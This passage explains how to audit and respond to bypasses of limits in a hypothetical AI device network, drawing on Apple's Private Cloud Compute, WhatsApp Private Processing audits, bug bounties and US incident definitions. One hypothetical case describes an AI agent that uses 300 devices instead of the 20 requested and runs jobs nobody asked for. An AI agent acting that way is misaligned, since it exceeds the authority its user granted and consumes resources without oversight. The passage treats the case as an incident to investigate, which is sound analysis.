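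Customers and researchers can exchange the roots they have received. A more systematic defense uses witnesses, outside organizations that sign a new root only after checking that it extends the last one they signed. Suppose there are five witnesses and customers' software requires signatures from four. Two conflicting roots would need eight signatures altogether, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. If the software required only three signatures, one dishonest witness could be enough, because it could sign both roots while two honest witnesses saw one history and the other two saw the other. But requiring four signatures also means that nobody can use a new release if two witnesses go offline.

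In an audit of how WhatsApp stores contacts, NCC Group (2024), a security consultancy, described a split-view attack that could have let compromised WhatsApp infrastructure obtain users' secrets. An outside company, Cloudflare, maintains the log for WhatsApp's newer Private Processing system, which runs AI on users' messages. Trail of Bits, another security firm, lists this arrangement's reliance on a single honest party among its findings in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) and rates it as informational, the lowest severity.

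The company behind the example network could also log things other than software. Logging every version of Rule B's list of approved models would prevent it from secretly sending a different list to a few devices. Logging each exception to Rule C, with the reviewers' signatures, would let customers see how often the company grants exceptions. Somebody still has to read the entries, because logging a program's hash doesn't check whether the program is harmful.

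### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute (PCC), Apple's service for AI requests too large for an iPhone, runs in data centers, so it is not a device network. It is still a good case for studying review because Apple planned for outside inspection from the start. In 2024 Apple set five requirements:

1. Stateless computation: the servers use a person's data only to answer the request and keep none of it afterward, even in logs.
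2. Enforceable guarantees: technical measures enforce the privacy promises, without relying on outside parts such as the machines that distribute traffic.
3. No privileged runtime access: Apple's staff have no special way into a running server, even during a serious outage.
4. Non-targetability: an attacker cannot go after one person's data without attacking the system broadly, which is more likely to attract notice.
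5. Verifiable transparency: researchers can check the promises, and can confirm that the software they inspected is the software in use.

Two measures meet the fourth requirement. Requests pass through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address. The user's device also encrypts each request for only a small group of servers, so one compromised server can read only a small share of requests.

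The fifth requirement depends on a transparency log, where Apple records the measurements of all PCC code. A user's device sends data only to servers whose measurements match a logged release. Apple also promised to publish the binary of every production release within 90 days of logging it, or once the relevant software updates are available if that is sooner. A harmful release could therefore run for up to 90 days before outsiders could inspect it. Its hash would stay in the log, so Apple could not later deny having approved it.

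Apple also inspects the hardware, and such inspections would be very difficult to carry out in people's homes. Staff take high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing it and activating a switch that detects tampering. They check the server again when it reaches the data center, while an observer from outside Apple monitors the process. In the example network, reviewers could examine the official software thoroughly and still not know what was inside 50,000 private computers.

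### The extension to Google Cloud

Apple announced on 8 June 2026 that PCC would also run on Google Cloud, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). PCC had previously run only on servers with Apple's own chips. The new servers combine Intel processors with TDX, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan chip, which checks a server's hardware and software as it starts. TDX is one of the protections that TEE.fail defeated in 2025. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company does not rely on confidential computing alone and describes two additions.

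An append-only ledger lists all the Google Cloud hardware that PCC uses. It can help show that a server belongs to Google, which a standard attestation cannot show, provided that something checks the ledger before trusting a server and that nobody can add a compromised machine to the ledger.

The other addition concerns components that could leak users' data if an attacker took them over. Their attestations must rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. For example, an attacker with a stolen Intel key might then also need to defeat Google's Titan chip.

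InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* concludes that compromising one vendor would not be enough to break the chain of checks. That is a reasonable reading of the design, but Google both supplies one of the chips and runs the building, so the two barriers are less separate when the threat is Google itself or a government that can give Google orders. InfoQ quotes systems architect Jonathan Sandhu asking what happens if Google must comply with a government demand that Apple would have fought.

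Apple still decides which software its devices trust. It promised to publish all the binaries for the Google servers, provide public research tools and let researchers work on live servers through its bounty program. It also said these servers would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections throughout the summer preview period".

Some of the promised detail came quickly. On 11 June, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) wrote in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple had built open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders could inspect it. Later that month Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, gave a public explanation of PCC that *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (Converge Digest, 2026) called the company's most detailed yet. He presented a four-level scale for the security of cloud AI, on which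 Level 0 means relying largely on policy. Apple designed the scale, and its upper levels closely match PCC's features, so a high rating for PCC is not independent evidence of its security.

Converge Digest described researchers' access to the Google version as still to come. InfoQ reported in July that the rollout was continuing and that an updated security guide would follow later in 2026. Apple has since released iOS 27, and its new version of Siri sends harder requests to PCC, according to SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data*. However, Apple does not appear to have announced that the full protections are in place on Google Cloud, or to have published the updated guide. It is therefore unclear to outsiders which of the promised protections were active when the public started using iOS 27.

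### The dispute over reproducible builds

The flyingpenguin blog post *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* argues that Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) lacks reproducible builds, and that nobody outside Apple can therefore confirm that the servers run the published source code.

Apple addresses verification by publishing binaries. It says it makes every production image available, including the operating system, and periodically releases part of the security-critical source code. Researchers can hash a published binary and compare it with the log, and users' devices accept only servers with a logged measurement. These checks establish which binary is running, but not that it was built from the published source code, and Apple's description of the design does not promise reproducible builds.

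The criticism is therefore correct about source code, but researchers can still inspect the running binary. Apple has made that somewhat easier by publishing two important pieces of startup software unencrypted. The work is still slow and few people can do it, and a reproducible build would let many more people examine what runs. Trail of Bits rated the same gap in WhatsApp's system as High severity.

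flyingpenguin also overstates the similarity between the two systems by saying that they use the same technology. WhatsApp's system relies on AMD's processor protection, while PCC on Google Cloud relies on Intel's, although both use Nvidia GPUs. The post also counts WhatsApp's reproducibility problem separately from eight other High findings, when it was one of the eight.

### Audits that companies commission

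Apple pays for a regular audit of how it prepares and checks PCC servers. According to Apple, a new report appears every quarter and covers the previous 12 months, so the review is ongoing. The auditor gives no opinion on Apple's AI services, so the audit does not show that Apple's private AI as a whole has passed independent review.

EY (2026) concluded that Apple's controls were effective for the year to 30 April 2026. Apple chose the boundaries of the system and the categories of criteria. EY did not test the work of three other companies that provide physical security at some of the data centers, so the audit covers custody only in part. The audit period also ended before Apple announced the move to Google Cloud.

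Anyone can download the report from Apple's website, but a notice at the front says it is for Apple and certain customers and researchers, and forbids other readers to disclose any part of it. Those terms fit badly with the purpose of public review, which is to let people discuss and challenge the findings.

WhatsApp's Private Processing received a much closer examination before its launch. Meta, WhatsApp's owner, hired two security firms to look for flaws in the system, which lets users have an AI model summarize their messages inside trusted execution environments (TEEs) on Meta's servers.

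Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, report the work by Trail of Bits. Six consultants spent a total of 12 engineer-weeks on it in February 2025. They had full access to the source code, the documentation and the deployed machines, and they assumed that the attacker might be a Meta employee with physical access. They did not attempt physical attacks, however, and did not review AMD's or Nvidia's built-in software or the relay that hides users' addresses. They found 28 issues and later returned twice to check Meta's repairs:

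| Severity | Fully fixed | Partly fixed | Not fixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Medium | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Informational | 5 | 2 | 5 | 12 |

Several of these flaws would have let a compromised system pass attestation. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the system loaded some configuration files after taking its measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used them to run harmful code without invalidating the attestation. The attestations also lacked a fresh random number from the user's device, so an attacker who broke into one TEE could have reused its old attestation indefinitely. Meta fixed both problems.

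According to the same post, Meta patched the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. That sounds more complete than the table, which lists two High issues as only partly fixed. Meta gave reasons for leaving the eight minor issues unfixed. Hess and colleagues found no sign that Meta could obtain users' data while the servers processed it or that the system kept data afterward.

Meta engaged the other firm, NCC Group, in late January 2025 to assess the security and privacy of the message summaries, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025). The consultants worked remotely and spent 115 person-days on the audit, according to CyberInsider. They relied mainly on reading source code, and their task included retesting Meta's fixes (NCC Group, 2025). heise online's *Writing Help* reports 21 findings from NCC Group and 49 from the two firms together, though the 49 may include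 duplicates.

Overlap between auditors is useful, because it gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Suppose two teams separately examine the example network's software. One finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 flaws appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's flaws. If it found half of all the flaws, the total is

20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

The teams found 25 different flaws between them, so about five remain. The real number is probably higher, since the calculation assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, and both teams are likely to miss the hardest ones.

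NCC Group also reviewed Private AI Compute, Google's cloud service for private AI requests. NCC Group's *Reports* lists that review under 2025, as well as work for Google in 2024 and for WhatsApp in 2023 and 2024. A firm with several contracts from the same companies could lose business by offending them. But NCC Group published the split-view finding about WhatsApp in 2024, and Meta hired it again a few months later, so repeat business evidently doesn't prevent a firm from publishing criticism.

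### Bug bounties

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who finds and reports a security flaw. Researchers choose what to examine and need no contract. SecurityWeek reported that Apple's bounties for PCC range from $50,000 to $1 million. Apple also provides a virtual research environment that lets people run PCC software on their own Macs, inspect each release and check that the transparency log is consistent. Apple opened these tools to everyone in October 2024 after giving auditors and selected researchers early access, according to an Apple statement quoted in *Security Research on Private Cloud Compute* (2024).

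In 2026 Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, used the research environment to find a flaw in the way PCC servers start. According to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), an attacker could have written files with the highest level of access and redirected operating data about AI requests to another server. Apple paid him $150,000. Belfiore (2026), in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple*, reports that a tampered test server and a clean one gave the same attestation result. Selmanaj did not touch the servers that handle real users' requests, and Apple fixed the flaw.

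Attestation had not revealed the tampering. An outsider found it because Apple had given him realistic software to test and a reason to spend time on it. Opening a system to inspection does not mean people will find its flaws quickly, and his account appeared about 21 months after the tools became public.

Bounties work partly through numbers. If 20 researchers each have an independent 5% chance of finding a particular flaw within a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is

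1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or about 64%. But a researcher with a 5% chance of earning $150,000 can expect only $7,500 on average for what may be months of work, and less if somebody else might report the flaw first. If the company behind the example network offered $2,000 instead, the average would be $100. Few professionals would look, and the company might then take the lack of reports as evidence that its software was secure.

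A bounty also pays only for success, so researchers have little reason to write up a careful search that found nothing. Commissioned auditors get paid either way and can say which parts they examined. Bounty researchers can keep examining new releases after the auditors' contract ends, as long as those releases interest them.

### Breaches in progress and later versions

An audit does not stop a breach in progress. If an intruder starts copying requests from the example network, an earlier favorable report does not protect those requests. After the intruder has the data, reviewers might find the cause in the records or recognize the same flaw in another system.

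Reviews also become outdated. Meta published its technical description, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), in June 2025 and revised it in March and October 2026. The revisions do not prove that the underlying software became less secure, but the 2025 audits do not cover anything Meta changed afterward. Hess and colleagues recommended further reviews because Meta was still developing the system while they examined it. EY similarly warns against applying its conclusions to later periods.

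Suppose the company behind the example network releases an update every two weeks and commissions one audit a year. The auditors examine one of the year's 26 releases. If the next release adds the line that copies every thousandth request, reviewers can get that release's hash from a transparency log the same day. But if they need a week to examine the new version, the company will have received copies of about 7,000 requests by the time they finish.

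The company could instead have devices refuse any update that lacks the reviewers' signatures. If the reviewers found the extra line, they could refuse to sign, and the update would not run. Their approval would then be part of the technical enforcement, though an owner could still alter a home computer to ignore the signature check.

Waiting a week for approval is dangerous when an update repairs a flaw that attackers already know about. Hess and colleagues suggest a compromise for a related case, when Meta must temporarily keep a new version private, perhaps because of an undisclosed vulnerability. A contracted outside reviewer would examine the changes and publicly report the result. The example network could let one reviewer approve an urgent repair within hours. That approval would expire after seven days unless a full examination led to a second signature.

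## When getting round a limit counts as a security incident

Suppose the company behind the example network learns that one owner altered the software on their computer and ran a banned model for a paying customer. The company finds no sign that anyone was harmed. It could exclude the owner and say nothing more, or it could treat the matter as a security incident, which would mean investigating how the owner did it, recording the findings and telling the people affected.

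### Vulnerabilities, bypasses and breaches of terms

People often use several words for the same event, although the events they describe call for different responses.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A weakness that could let somebody get round a limit | The device software fails to check the expiry date on Rule B's list |
| Bypass | An act that obtains what a use limit forbids, whether or not harm follows | An owner uses that weakness to run a withdrawn model for a customer |
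| Breach of terms | An act that breaks a contract or written rule | A customer pays late |
| Authorized exception | Something a limit normally forbids, but which the right people approved beforehand | Two reviewers let a customer use 3,000 devices |
| Incident | An event that calls for a security response | An owner reads strangers' requests |

Some events fit several of these descriptions. A customer who uses three accounts to get round Rule C has bypassed a limit and breached the terms without exploiting a software error. An authorized exception is not a bypass, because Rule C allows the reviewers to grant it.

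### The American legal definition

American law defines an incident broadly. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020), which cover the information security of federal agencies, an occurrence is an incident if it meets either of two conditions:

- It "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system.
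- It is a violation, or an imminent threat of a violation, "of law, security policies, security procedures, or acceptable use policies".

An incident therefore does not require harm. If the example network adopted this definition and made Rule B part of its acceptable use policy, running a banned model would be an incident even if the model only wrote a birthday poem. The definition also covers accidents, because it refers to an occurrence, not an attack.

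The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes security guidance for the government, uses the same definition. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) distinguish incidents from events, which are any observable occurrences involving computers, such as a login. They call an event adverse if it has a negative consequence, whatever the cause, and say that deciding whether such an event points to an incident often takes further analysis. All seven of their examples of incidents involve an attacker, and most describe serious consequences. The definition does not require harm, though someone who read only the examples could easily conclude that it does.

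Another US government team's *Incident Response Guide* uses NIST's earlier wording, which also includes policy violations, and calls it "deliberately broad".

The statute does not bind a private company that runs a device network. But the Homeland Security Acquisition Regulations' *Definitions* repeat its definition in rules for government contracts, so a contract could bind a company to it. A company could also adopt the definition voluntarily.

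### The argument for treating every bypass as an incident

The case for a broad definition rests on four premises:

1. A bypass shows that a protection has failed.
2. The same route may work on every device.
3. Nobody knows the full extent of a bypass at first.
4. A quiet internal fix leaves people who relied on the limit uninformed.

If these are true, the company should open an incident whenever it learns of a bypass, and lower the priority later if the bypass proves minor. Waiting for evidence of harm would be circular, because the company usually has to investigate to find that evidence. A company that investigates only proven harm also has a financial reason not to look hard for it.

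### Disagreements about whether a protection failed

A protection has failed when an owner defeats a technical check, but some other bypasses involve no such failure. If a customer splits a job among three accounts, the coordinator's counter works as its programmers intended, even though the company has failed to enforce the limit it announced.

People can also disagree about what a protection was supposed to do. The macOS feature Gatekeeper checks a program downloaded from the web when the user first opens it, and macOS then normally blocks other software from altering the program. In July 2026, *Silent Replacement of Trusted macOS App Executables*, by Talal Haj Bakry and Tommy Mysk, described how malicious software already running under the user's account could still replace the program without a warning. The replacement could then ask for private files, and macOS would show the request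 under the trusted program's name and icon.

According to Mysk, Apple gave five reasons for not treating this as a security issue:

- The demonstration replaces the whole application instead of modifying an existing signed program.
- The attacker must already be running software as the user, and can replace only applications that the user owns.
- The replacement does not inherit the original program's permissions, so the user has to approve new requests.
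- Persuading a user to approve them is social engineering, meaning that the attacker tricks a person instead of defeating a protection.
- Apple designed Gatekeeper to check programs before their first launch, not to protect files that the user owns and later changes.

The researchers agree that their method does not bypass Gatekeeper or the permission system. They object that users may approve a request because macOS makes it look as if it came from a program they trust. SC Media's *macOS Gatekeeper vulnerability allows app replacement* (2026) still called the method a bypass and attributed it to a flaw in Gatekeeper's defenses.

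Apple can reasonably argue that Gatekeeper worked as intended. But macOS normally prevents other software from altering an installed program, and the researchers achieved what that protection is meant to prevent. By the definitions used here, they found a vulnerability. They did not report any real attack that used it, so there is no evidence of an incident.

Apple closed the report on 14 July, 40 days after receiving it. Later that month it released fixes for three flaws. These appear to be the ones Mysk described, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *Apple Patches Everything (July 2026)* (2026), though its author had seen no confirmation. Apple may therefore have repaired something it had said needed no security fix.

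A company can avoid some of these disputes by publishing in advance what each protection is meant to prevent. Intel and AMD did this when they excluded physical attacks from their threat models. Such an exclusion can settle whether a manufacturer broke its promise, but a customer whose request leaks through an excluded attack still loses their privacy.

### How far a bypass might spread

The 50,000 computers in the example network run the same software, so one owner's method of skipping Rule B's check would probably work on the others. A stolen password, by contrast, opens only the accounts that use it, and an attacker who physically alters the hardware has to get to each machine.

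The company often can't tell at first which kind of bypass it has found. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that a newly discovered method works on all 50,000 devices, and that otherwise it works on one. The average number of devices at risk is

0.01 × 50,000 + 0.99 × 1 ≈ 501

Almost all of that number comes from the unlikely case. A company that assumes every bypass is a one-off will usually be right, but the rare mistake could affect the whole network.

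A single method can also work against several companies' products. Infosecurity Magazine's *macOS Flaw Lets Standard Users Disable EDR and MDM* reports that XM Cyber, a security firm, found a way for an ordinary Mac user to switch off software that businesses install to detect attacks and manage computers. XM Cyber said the weakness affected many applications and the method left almost no forensic trace. Kandji's product received a fix and an entry in the public catalog of vulnerabilities. CrowdStrike, which makes another of the products, blamed macOS and added ways to detect and block the technique.

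When a method leaves no trace, it is hard to tell how many people have used it, and inspections give only a rough idea. If the company inspects 500 random computers and finds one with altered software, its best estimate is 100 in the whole network, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 550, assuming that inspectors recognize every alteration.

The coordinator's billing records, by contrast, might show within a day how many devices a customer used. The premise that nobody knows the extent of a bypass at first is therefore strong for bypasses in owners' homes but weaker for those the coordinator records.

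### Who relied on the limit

The strongest reason to do more than repair the flaw is that a repair protects only later requests. If an owner has already read a customer's request and found a password in it, the customer needs to know so they can change the password.

Not every bypass counts as a security incident. Suppose a company limits its own engineers to 50 devices for experiments and one uses 60. If the company never told anyone outside about this limit, nobody outside relied on it, so the bypass would not count.

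Classifying something as an incident also does not ensure that anyone is told about it. The company could investigate thoroughly and keep the result secret. The premise supports a duty to tell people, and the classification helps only if the company's procedures require incidents to be reported to them by set deadlines.

Together, the premises justify recording every bypass of a published use limit as an incident and investigating it promptly, but not an emergency response each time, since some bypasses are limited, fully documented and harmless.

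### Hard cases in the example network

An owner who stops taking jobs and then alters the network's software out of curiosity has not caused an incident. The owner has obtained nothing that Rules A, B or C forbid, and the company has lost one of its 50,000 devices. The company should cancel any key still on the device that unlocks customers' data. If the owner starts accepting jobs again with the altered software, that is an incident even if the owner never looks at a request, because customers would be sending requests to a computer that no longer follows the rules.

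A researcher might make the same alteration to test whether owners can read requests. If the researcher disconnects the computer from the real network and uses only invented requests, success reveals a vulnerability but is not an incident. Drinor Selmanaj tested Apple's Private Cloud Compute in roughly this way.

If strangers' requests reach the researcher's computer during the test, the company should open an incident, because those customers have lost the privacy that Rule A promised them. Good intentions still matter a great deal when the company decides how to treat the researcher. Expelling or suing someone who deleted the requests and reported the flaw at once would be foolish, because the next researcher might then keep quiet.

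The customer who runs 2,700 devices through three accounts has exceeded Rule C's cap, which applies to each customer, not each account. The company should treat this as an incident, although a fairly small one if the jobs were harmless. It first has to confirm that one person controls all three accounts, because three colleagues who share an office internet connection might look like one customer.

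Suppose a company employee adds a banned model to Rule B's approved list because a favored client asked for it. Every device accepts the new list because its signature is valid. Being able to change the list does not give the employee permission to do so, even if the employee calls the change an authorized exception. A genuine exception needs an existing procedure, approval from someone who does not benefit, a time limit and a record that others can inspect. Rule B has no procedure for exceptions, so the employee has bypassed it.

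This is more serious than one owner running the same model on one computer, because the change affects all 50,000 devices and the company has a motive to excuse it. The chief executive could not make it an authorized exception by approving it afterward. The company could publicly change Rule B for the future, but that would not alter what happened while customers believed the old rule was in force.

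In the last case, a customer tells an AI agent to translate some manuals on 20 devices, but it uses 300 and runs several other jobs that nobody requested. It has not broken Rule C, since 300 is well under 1,000. For the customer, this is an incident if the agent violated the customer's own policy on what agents may do. Neither the customer nor the company has to settle whether the agent intended to disobey, because the American definition doesn't require intent.

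The coordinator has less to go on, because it received valid requests from a valid account. If it had promised to hold the agent to 20 devices, the extra use would be a bypass of the network's limit too. Even without such a promise, the company should investigate once the customer reports the problem. If 200 customers used the same agent software and each copy took 280 extra devices, the copies would try to use

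200 × 280 = 56,000 extra devices

which is more than the whole network, while every customer stayed within Rule C.

### The objection that there would be too many reports

A company that investigates every suspected bypass may not have time for the dangerous ones. Apple's recent experience partly supports this objection. In June 2026 Apple capped the number of vulnerability reports a researcher may have open at once and added a 30-day cooling-off period, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. Apple attributed the change to a rise in AI-generated reports across the industry, and said researchers could easily request a higher limit.

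The cap also delayed a genuine report. Bynario, a small security company, had found a flaw that let someone with a Mac's screen-sharing password create files with the highest level of access. The flaw had a severity score of 8.6 out of 10. TechRadar's *Une faille critique de macOS a failli passer sous le radar* reports that Bynario couldn't submit it earlier because the company had reached its limit after reporting more than 50 bugs in three weeks. 9to5Mac, citing the Financial Times, gives a figure of five bugs reported that year. Apple eventually contacted Bynario and fixed the flaw on 27 July.

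A cap on each researcher's reports most restricts those who submit the most, who may be spammers or unusually productive experts. Apple's *Terms and Conditions* for its bounty program also let it remove people who repeatedly submit false claims, including AI-assisted reports that no human has checked. HackerOne, which runs bounty programs for other companies, favors filtering out poor reports early, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026).

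Early filtering can save a lot of work. Suppose the example network receives 1,000 reports a month, of which 20 are genuine. A full investigation of each would take 8 hours, or 8,000 hours altogether. If a ten-minute check picks out all 20 genuine reports and 80 false ones, the total falls to

1,000 × 10 minutes + 100 × 8 hours ≈ 967 hours

The check will miss some genuine reports in practice, so people need a way to ask for a second look.

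A flood of reports is a good reason to filter claims before investigating them, but not to ignore a bypass the company has confirmed. The company also needs its own employees to report suspicions freely. 18F's *Security incidents* tells staff of a US government technology team that "it's always OK to err on the side of reporting" and that the response teams are used to false alarms. That advice suits employees better than strangers who can generate hundreds of reports with AI and hope for a payment.

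### Owners' rights over their own devices

People who own a computer can reasonably expect to inspect it, repair it and change its software. If a company could call every alteration a security incident, it might treat owners as attackers for using their own property.

American copyright law already limits what owners may do. A 1998 law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, generally forbids people to get round technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including computer programs. Every three years the government grants temporary exemptions. The current ones, in the Federal Register (2024), include several that bear on device networks:

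| Device or activity | What the exemption permits | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Smartphones and other mobile devices | Running lawfully obtained apps, or removing software | The device must have an operating system designed mainly for mobile use |
| Cars | Diagnosis, repair or lawful modification of a vehicle function | It excludes programs accessed through a separate subscription |
| Consumer devices in general | Diagnosis, maintenance or repair | Repair means restoring the device's original working state |
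| Good-faith security research | Testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw | The researcher must work in an environment designed to avoid harm |

The mobile exemption would not cover an ordinary home computer in the example network, and removing Rule B's check is not a repair. If Tesla ran strangers' AI jobs on parked cars, an owner who altered the car's software to stop the jobs might rely on the vehicle exemption, but it is unclear whether running them would count as a vehicle function. Many owners will not need an exemption, because actions such as uninstalling a program normally don't involve breaking a lock.

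The research exemption covers a device the researcher has lawfully acquired, so they could test a home computer without asking the company. Testing the coordinator's servers would require the operator's authorization. Even research that qualifies may break other laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

The Copyright Office rejected a separate exemption for AI research in 2024 (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). But it also clarified that common techniques for testing AI do not violate this part of the law, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office*.

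These protections look likely to last. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the official in charge intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which will get a fuller review. Renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

Companies should judge an alteration by its effect on other people. Owners should be free to change their computers and leave the network, but not to accept a stranger's request while their computer falsely reports that it runs the approved software. A company that follows this distinction can investigate the exposure of a customer's data without claiming authority over what owners do with their machines afterward.

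### Using security to shut out rivals

The American definition has a weakness when a private company applies it, because the company writes its own acceptable use policy. Suppose a rival network offers owners better pay, and the company behind the example network bans the rival's software from its devices. An owner who installs both programs has violated the policy. The company could then announce a "security incident", expel the owner and frighten other owners away from the rival.

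Companies mix security or technical arguments with commercial interests, as Nvidia did with its mining limiter. A limit can still be useful when the company has a commercial motive for it, since a rival's software might really contain code that reads customers' requests.

The company could reserve the word "incident" for violations of limits that protect customers, owners or the public, and treat violations of purely commercial rules as breaches of terms. It would have to publish the protective limits in advance and explain whom each one protects. Outside reviewers could then overrule the company if it called competition an attack or dismissed a real exposure as a minor breach of terms. An expelled owner should be able to ask those reviewers to examine the evidence.

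### A scale of severity

A company that counts every bypass as an incident needs a way to decide which ones deserve the most attention. The example network could use this scale:

| Level | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No incident | Nobody has bypassed a limit and no attack appears imminent | An owner leaves the network and then alters the software |
| 1: Minor | The company knows the full extent, and no private data was at risk | A customer uses two accounts to run 1,100 devices for ten minutes |
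| 2: Moderate | A few devices stopped following a limit that others rely on, or a working attack is public | One altered computer kept taking jobs |
| 3: Serious | Somebody read other people's requests, or a bypass affected much of the network | An employee secretly added a banned model to the approved list |
| 4: Critical | An attacker can control or deceive the network as a whole, or exposure is widespread and continuing | A thief has the key that signs software updates |

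While the extent of a bypass is unknown, the company should place it one level higher than the evidence so far supports. The case of the owner who ran a banned model for a paying customer would therefore start at level 3. If investigators established that the alteration had not spread to other computers and that the owner had read no requests, they could lower the case to level 2. If they found the altered software for sale, the case would stay at level 3 until the company knew how many owners had bought it.

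## Responding to a bypass and reporting it

When NIST published the previous edition of its incident guidance in 2012, a response usually took a day or two, and teams could work through it in fixed stages. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, according to Nelson and colleagues, whose guidance replaced that edition in April 2025. They want teams to share lessons as they learn them instead of waiting until the response is over. Their guidance sets out what a response should achieve but gives few detailed instructions, because techniques change too quickly. The operators of a device network therefore have to write their own procedure before a bypass happens.

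After a bypass, the company behind the example network has to detect it, preserve the evidence, contain the damage, notify people, repair the weakness, readmit devices and publish its findings. These steps overlap, and customers may need a warning before anyone knows exactly what happened.

Suppose every computer in the network has a trusted execution environment (TEE), and customers encrypt each request directly to the device that will run it. One owner has extracted the signing key from their computer's processor and used it to forge an attestation, so they can now read everything customers send to that device.

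### Noticing a false attestation

The forged attestation passes the company's checks, so the company needs some other sign that something is wrong.

Nelson and colleagues recommend deception technology, which means planting something that only an intruder would touch. For example, the company could send 1,000 fake requests a day from invented customers, each containing a different password to an unused account. If somebody tries one of the passwords, the company can look up which device received it. Over 90 days, a device has about an 83% chance of receiving at least one decoy:

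1 − (1 − 1/50,000)⁹⁰,⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.83

A decoy also works only if the owner uses it. If attackers try only one in ten of the passwords they find, the chance of catching a particular attacker within 90 days falls to about 16%. An owner who reads requests out of curiosity but never uses what they find will not trigger a decoy.

Response times can provide a second clue. If a device claims to have an old processor but answers three times as fast as that processor can, the work is probably running on another machine. Outsiders may notice a bypass before the company does, perhaps because they find an attack kit for sale, so the company needs a way for them to report it.

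### Preserving the evidence

The company cannot seize a computer in somebody's home, and an owner who learns of the investigation can erase it. The company should therefore copy its own records before it suspends the device. The most useful ones are:

- every attestation the device has sent, with the nonce it answered
- the jobs and permissions the device received, with their times
- the device's internet addresses and response times
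- the approved software list in force on each date.

Nelson and colleagues advise teams to protect the integrity of this material, restrict who can see it and record what the investigators do. The company could also put a hash of the copied records in a transparency log. If the owner later accused the company of inventing evidence, the company could show that the records had not changed since the first hour.

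Investigators may want to watch the suspect device for a while to learn how the attack works. Each device receives about 20 requests a day, so a week of watching would expose another 140 requests. The coordinator can avoid this by sending it only decoys. Nelson and colleagues warn that any delay in shutting an attacker out is dangerous, and say the team should consult its lawyers before delaying.

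### A timeline for one false attestation

Suppose somebody tries a decoy password at 09:00 on a Tuesday. Only one device received that password, and that device joined the network 90 days ago. The company offers its software to owners in the European Union, so EU reporting deadlines apply.

| Time since discovery | What the company does | Whom it tells |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | Links the password to the device | The employee on call |
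| 15 minutes | Copies the records and opens the incident at level 4 | The response team |
| 20 minutes | Sends the device only decoys and stops admitting new devices | Nobody outside the company |
| 2 hours | Finds suspicious response times, blocks the device and suspends the owner's three other computers | Senior managers, lawyers and the three reviewers |
| 4 hours | Identifies 1,800 requests from 700 customers | Those 700 customers |
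| By 24 hours | Submits an early warning | National and EU cybersecurity authorities, and the owner |
| By 72 hours | Submits a fuller report | The same authorities and, where the law requires it, a data protection authority |
| Day 10 | Changes its rules for the affected type of processor and starts readmitting devices | All owners and customers |
| Within a month of the fuller report | Submits its final report and publishes its findings | The authorities and the public |

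Somebody has apparently read a request, which is level 3, but the incident starts at level 4 because the company does not yet know how far the problem extends. The decoy is strong evidence but not proof, because a thief could have stolen the password from the system that creates the decoys. The team has to check that system too. Until it has, it should suspend the owner rather than expel them, and hold any unpaid earnings.

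The company might have 4,000 other devices with the same type of processor, or 8% of the network. Until the investigation is further along, a reasonable compromise is to send those devices only jobs that customers have marked as not sensitive. Suspending them all would punish thousands of people over one case, but leaving them alone would be reckless if someone is selling an attack kit.

Different keys need different treatment:

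| Key or secret | What the company does |
|---|---|
| The public key in the forged attestation | Tells customers' software to stop using it |
| The processor's attestation key | Rejects it, since only the manufacturer can issue a new one |
| Any secret that all devices share | Replaces it everywhere, after closing admissions |
| The key to a secret AI model the device received | Uses a new key for the next model and presumes the owner has copied the current one |
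| The key that signs software updates | Leaves it alone, because it was never on the device |
| Passwords inside customers' requests | Asks the customers to change them |

Resetting a processor can change its identifier, so the company should block the owner's account and payment details as well as the chip.

### Which past requests to presume exposed

The device received 20 requests a day for 90 days, and the company should presume that the owner read all 1,800. The device's earlier attestations cannot narrow the period, because the owner may have forged those too. Even if its answers became suspiciously fast only 30 days ago, the owner could have been reading requests for weeks before moving the work to a faster machine. The company should first contact the senders of the 600 requests from the last 30 days.

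The warning should give the date and time of each affected request, say that a stranger may have read it, and advise the customer to change any password or key it contained. It doesn't need to describe how the attack worked, since those details could help other owners copy it.

These numbers depend heavily on the network's design. If every device used the same key, anyone who had recorded the network's encrypted traffic could use that key to read all 90 million requests from those 90 days.

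### When there are no records to examine

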